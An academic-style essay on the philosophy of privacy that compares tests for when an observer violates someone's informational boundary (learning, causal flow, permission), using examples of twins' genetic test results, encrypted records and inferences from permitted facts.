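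In *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, Lundgren (2021) offers a different explanation, that people can violate someone's right to privacy just by putting her privacy at serious risk. Munch objects that a terrible reasoner might read a woman's diary and form only false beliefs. There was almost no risk that the reasoner would learn anything, but reading the diary still seems wrong.

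An account based on inquiry explains these cases better than one based on risk, but it depends on what a person was trying to do. Andrei Marmor describes a man who plays with his new X-ray machine and carelessly aims it at a woman's house, without wanting to find anything out. Munch can cover this case only by extending the account to any step that could form part of an inquiry, even if nobody is inquiring.

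Bulk collection is a causal flow, since different emails would have put different data on the agency's disks. Whether it is also a gain in knowledge depends on who counts as the observer. Under the possible-worlds definition, the agency knew what the emails said as soon as it stored them. An analyst who hasn't opened them doesn't know what they say, but unlike an eavesdropper who has only a one-time-pad ciphertext, she can find out by opening the file.

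### Inferences from permitted facts

Inference raises the opposite problem, because someone can learn a secret without collecting anything she had no right to. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the principle that anyone who has obtained facts legitimately may infer whatever she wants from them without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work properly, which Smith didn't realize he was revealing. In another, Jones bores his neighbor, a data scientist, with technical details about his pickup truck. The neighbor finds from public data that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and infers that Jones probably does too.

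Mainz argues that whatever arises from an unobjectionable situation by unobjectionable steps is unobjectionable. This resembles Robert Nozick's view that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. Mainz adds that if Tom's inference violated Smith's rights, then merely having a thought could violate someone's rights. He accepts, however, that an inference can reduce a person's privacy without violating a right. He also allows that if Tom had asked about dialysis knowing that Smith didn't realize what the answer would reveal, Tom might have obtained his facts illegitimately.

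The two examples differ causally, which Mainz doesn't discuss. Smith is on dialysis because of his kidneys, so the secret affected what Tom heard. Jones's vote probably has no effect on his choice of truck, but where he lives or what work he does may influence both. If only causal flows can violate a boundary, the neighbor didn't violate one, but Tom needs a further excuse, such as Smith's choice to speak.

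Opponents of the principle can reply that an accurate prediction is as bad for its subject as a look through her wall. If software could infer what was in a woman's safe from her shopping as accurately as an X-ray device could detect it, she would have the same reason to mind. This is a good argument that inferences can harm people, but a less convincing one that whoever makes the inference has wronged them, because avoiding that wrong would require people to stop thinking about things they already know.

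Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from the norms of each social setting. *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, by Munch and Mainz, summarizes the theory as saying that every society has norms about which information may pass between which people. Friends, for instance, may tell each other intimate things but expect each other not to make them public. Nobody loses privacy when information moves in line with these norms. By this standard, a doctor may send a patient's results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, even if both would learn the same thing.

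Norms are useful for flows that nobody has time to approve one by one. They are less useful for new technology, because people may have no settled expectations about it. Norms can also be bad. If everyone in a village expected the postmaster to read their letters, the villagers would still have reason to object.

### Five tests and six cases

These views suggest five tests of whether an observer has violated someone's boundary:

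- Learning: the observer learned the secret.
- Flow: the secret had a causal effect on what she observed.
- Both: she learned the secret, and it had a causal effect on what she observed.
- Because: she learned the secret because of that effect.
- Permission: the secret had a causal effect on what she observed, and its owner had not permitted this.

A single secret is enough to compare them. Munch and Mainz describe identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, finds out that he has an inherited predisposition to a heart disease and posts the news online. Carl is furious, because he took a similar test years ago and told no one, knowing that the result would reveal Peter's predisposition as well as his own. Suppose, to extend their example, that everyone with two copies of a certain gene variant has the predisposition. Six things might then happen to Carl's secret:

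- Stolen ciphertext: a thief copies Carl's test result, which the laboratory has encrypted with a one-time pad. She doesn't have the key.
- Agreed silence: a laboratory worker has secretly agreed to phone an insurance agent by noon if Carl's result is clear. He doesn't phone.
- A relative's DNA: a stranger who knows that the twins are identical reads Peter's post.
- Deduction from prior knowledge: a family friend has known for years that both of Carl's parents have two copies of the variant. One evening she realizes that Carl must have two as well.
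- Plain copy: Carl's former wife, who overheard a doctor tell him the result when they were married, photographs the laboratory's letter without asking.
- Voluntary disclosure: Carl tells a friend.

In the table, "yes" means the case is a violation by that test. The last column gives the judgment that seems natural.

| Case | Learning | Flow | Both | Because | Permission | Natural judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
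| Stolen ciphertext | no | yes | no | no | yes | disputed |
| Agreed silence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | violation |
| A relative's DNA | yes | no | no | no | no | disputed |
| Deduction from prior knowledge | yes | no | no | no | no | no violation |
| Plain copy | no | yes | no | no | yes | violation |
| Voluntary disclosure | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no violation |

The results in two rows depend on definitions. The agent's silent phone is an effect of Carl's genes only if causation means difference-making. If causation means transmission, only the Learning test would detect a violation. The family friend learns something only in the everyday sense, because under the possible-worlds definition she knew Carl's secret as soon as she knew about his parents.

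### Learning or flow alone

People keep secrets so that others won't know them, and Learning is the only one of the five tests that detects every case where someone finds out. If an insurer raises Carl's premium based on his brother's DNA, Carl is no better off than if it had used his own.

But by this test, Carl's friend violates his boundary by listening to him, and the family friend does so by thinking. Munch quotes Thomson's remark that nobody can violate a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". Blaauw avoids this problem because his account is of lost privacy, and he says that whether there was also a violation depends on how the observer found out.

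A rule against causing others to learn Carl's secret would also restrict what Peter may say about his own body. Munch and Mainz argue that any duty of this kind could apply only in very special cases, though they don't settle whether Peter wronged Carl. Their argument rests partly on the principle that people must be able, at least in principle, to find out the facts that determine their duties. Peter knows that he has an identical twin, but a man who posts a photograph of his truck has little idea what a machine-learning model might infer from it about other drivers.

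An engineer can check for causal flow without knowing what anyone believes, which is a practical advantage. A system with no flow also stays safe if an observer later gets a key or a faster computer. The causal reading of differential privacy has a similar advantage, because its limit on the effect of one record holds however people's data are correlated.

Encryption is the worst case for Flow. A cipher is meant to let a message pass safely through other people's hands, but under Flow, every internet company that carries Carl's encrypted results violates his boundary. Flow also counts it as a violation when a friend hears the results from Carl himself.

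### Why requiring both is not enough

McLean's standard requires both a statistical and a causal dependency for a violation, so neither the thief with the unreadable ciphertext nor the reader of Peter's post has violated Carl's boundary. This result is attractive to system designers because it allows them to let ciphertext out and doesn't hold them responsible for correlations that no repair to the system could remove.

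Both and Because give the same answers in all six cases. They differ when an unreadable flow and an unrelated inference happen together. Suppose the thief copies the ciphertext and also reads Peter's post. Let S be 1 if Carl has the predisposition and 0 if he doesn't. The ciphertext is C = S ⊕ K, where K is a fair key bit. The post, T, is 1 if Peter has the predisposition, so it always equals S. If the thief starts out thinking that both values of S are equally likely, then

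P(S = 1 | C) = 1/2

P(S = 1 | T = 1) = 1

P(S = 1 | C, T = 1) = 1.

She has learned the secret, and the secret affected what she observed, because flipping S with the key held fixed would flip C. By Both, she has therefore violated Carl's boundary. But she learned nothing about the secret from the ciphertext alone, and it added nothing to what she learned from the post. If she had stayed at home and read the post, she would have learned just as much without violating the boundary under Both.

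Applying Both separately to each thing she observed would not rescue the test. Neither observation would count as a violation, because the ciphertext involves flow without learning and the post involves learning without flow. But the test would also clear a thief who took the ciphertext from one office and the key from another, because neither would tell her anything by itself, even though together they would give her the whole secret.

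Requiring the message to have an interventional effect on the ciphertext wouldn't solve the problem either, even though a message encrypted with a one-time pad has no such effect. Suppose the laboratory encrypted a long report using an ordinary cipher with a short key. The report would affect the probabilities of different ciphertexts, although the thief still couldn't read any of it. If she also read Peter's post, she would again meet both conditions without having learned anything from the theft.

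The Because test handles all these cases. It requires that the part of the observation affected by the secret change the observer's probabilities, either by itself or in combination with whatever else she finds. The thief who takes both the ciphertext and the key meets this condition, but the one who takes the ciphertext and reads the post doesn't. The words "by itself" matter when either of two sources would be enough to reveal the secret. If a thief steals an unencrypted result and reads Peter's post at the same moment, she would have learned the secret without the theft, but she still meets the condition because she could have learned it from the stolen page alone.

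The argument for Because is that it identifies the learning a boundary could have prevented. A lock on the laboratory door can stop people from reading Carl's secret in his file, but not from learning it from Peter.

This test does worst on the case of Carl's former wife. She learned nothing from the letter, so by this test she did nothing wrong by photographing it. But she now has proof of something she could previously only assert, and she can show it to people who don't know. The test would count a violation only once one of them looked at the photograph, which is too late to help Carl much. Similarly, an agency could store everyone's email and violate nobody's boundary until an analyst opened a file. The test also implies that Carl's friend violates Carl's boundary by listening, since the friend learns the secret because of what Carl says.

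### Permission

Of the five tests, only permission agrees with all four clear judgments in the table. It separates the friend Carl confides in from the insurance agent, although both learn the secret from its effects. Critch likewise treats a DNA exchange between two paramecia as respectful if each one's own decision rule leads it to open its membrane.

Someone can be pleased with the result of a privacy violation she never permitted. In an example from Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, a woman has hurt someone's feelings and nervously tells a close friend how she plans to apologize. The person she hurt eavesdrops out of vengeance, then reveals that she overheard the apology. The woman is relieved that she no longer has to deliver it, but the eavesdropper still violated her right to privacy. Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, appeals to a person's "deep self", which is more fundamental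 than a momentary wish. He argues that others must not make personal information about someone flow unless the flow expresses that person's deep self and doesn't conflict with it. That may be the right ideal, but a stranger would often struggle to tell whether a flow met it.

Many flows happen without anyone's permission but are no one's fault. In an example from Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, a couple are quarreling quietly behind closed doors when a gust of wind knocks down the front door and carries their voices across the street. A neighbor washing his car hears some of what they say. The couple didn't permit this, but he has done nothing wrong. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt therefore require that another agent be responsible for the loss of control, and Permission needs a similar condition.

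Under the Permission test, the thief who copies an unreadable ciphertext violates Carl's boundary just as much as one who copies a readable letter. This is defensible, since neither was allowed into his files and a key might turn up later. But Carl would much prefer the first theft, and Permission alone can't explain why. The Because test can, since only the thief who copied the letter learned his secret by doing so. Someone could therefore use Permission to decide whether there was a violation and Because to decide whether the thief learned Carl's secret from what she took.

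A harder problem for Permission is that people agree to share information without knowing what others can infer from it. Smith let Tom know that he was on dialysis, but didn't knowingly let Tom find out about his kidneys. If Smith only had to permit the flow, Tom did nothing wrong. If Smith had to permit each secret that the flow might reveal, Tom violated his boundary, and so does everyone who draws an unwelcome conclusion from what a friend has told them.

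Applying permission to the flow is more reasonable between friends, but it gives people little protection from companies that collect data to make inferences. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning makes protections based on individual control fail. Seemingly irrelevant data can reveal so much that people can't anticipate which of it they need to protect. A shopper who lets a store record her purchases may be revealing an illness she doesn't yet know she has. Nissenbaum's norms could limit what the store does with the record even though the shopper agreed to the recording, but someone would first have to decide which norms should apply to inferences nobody has made before.
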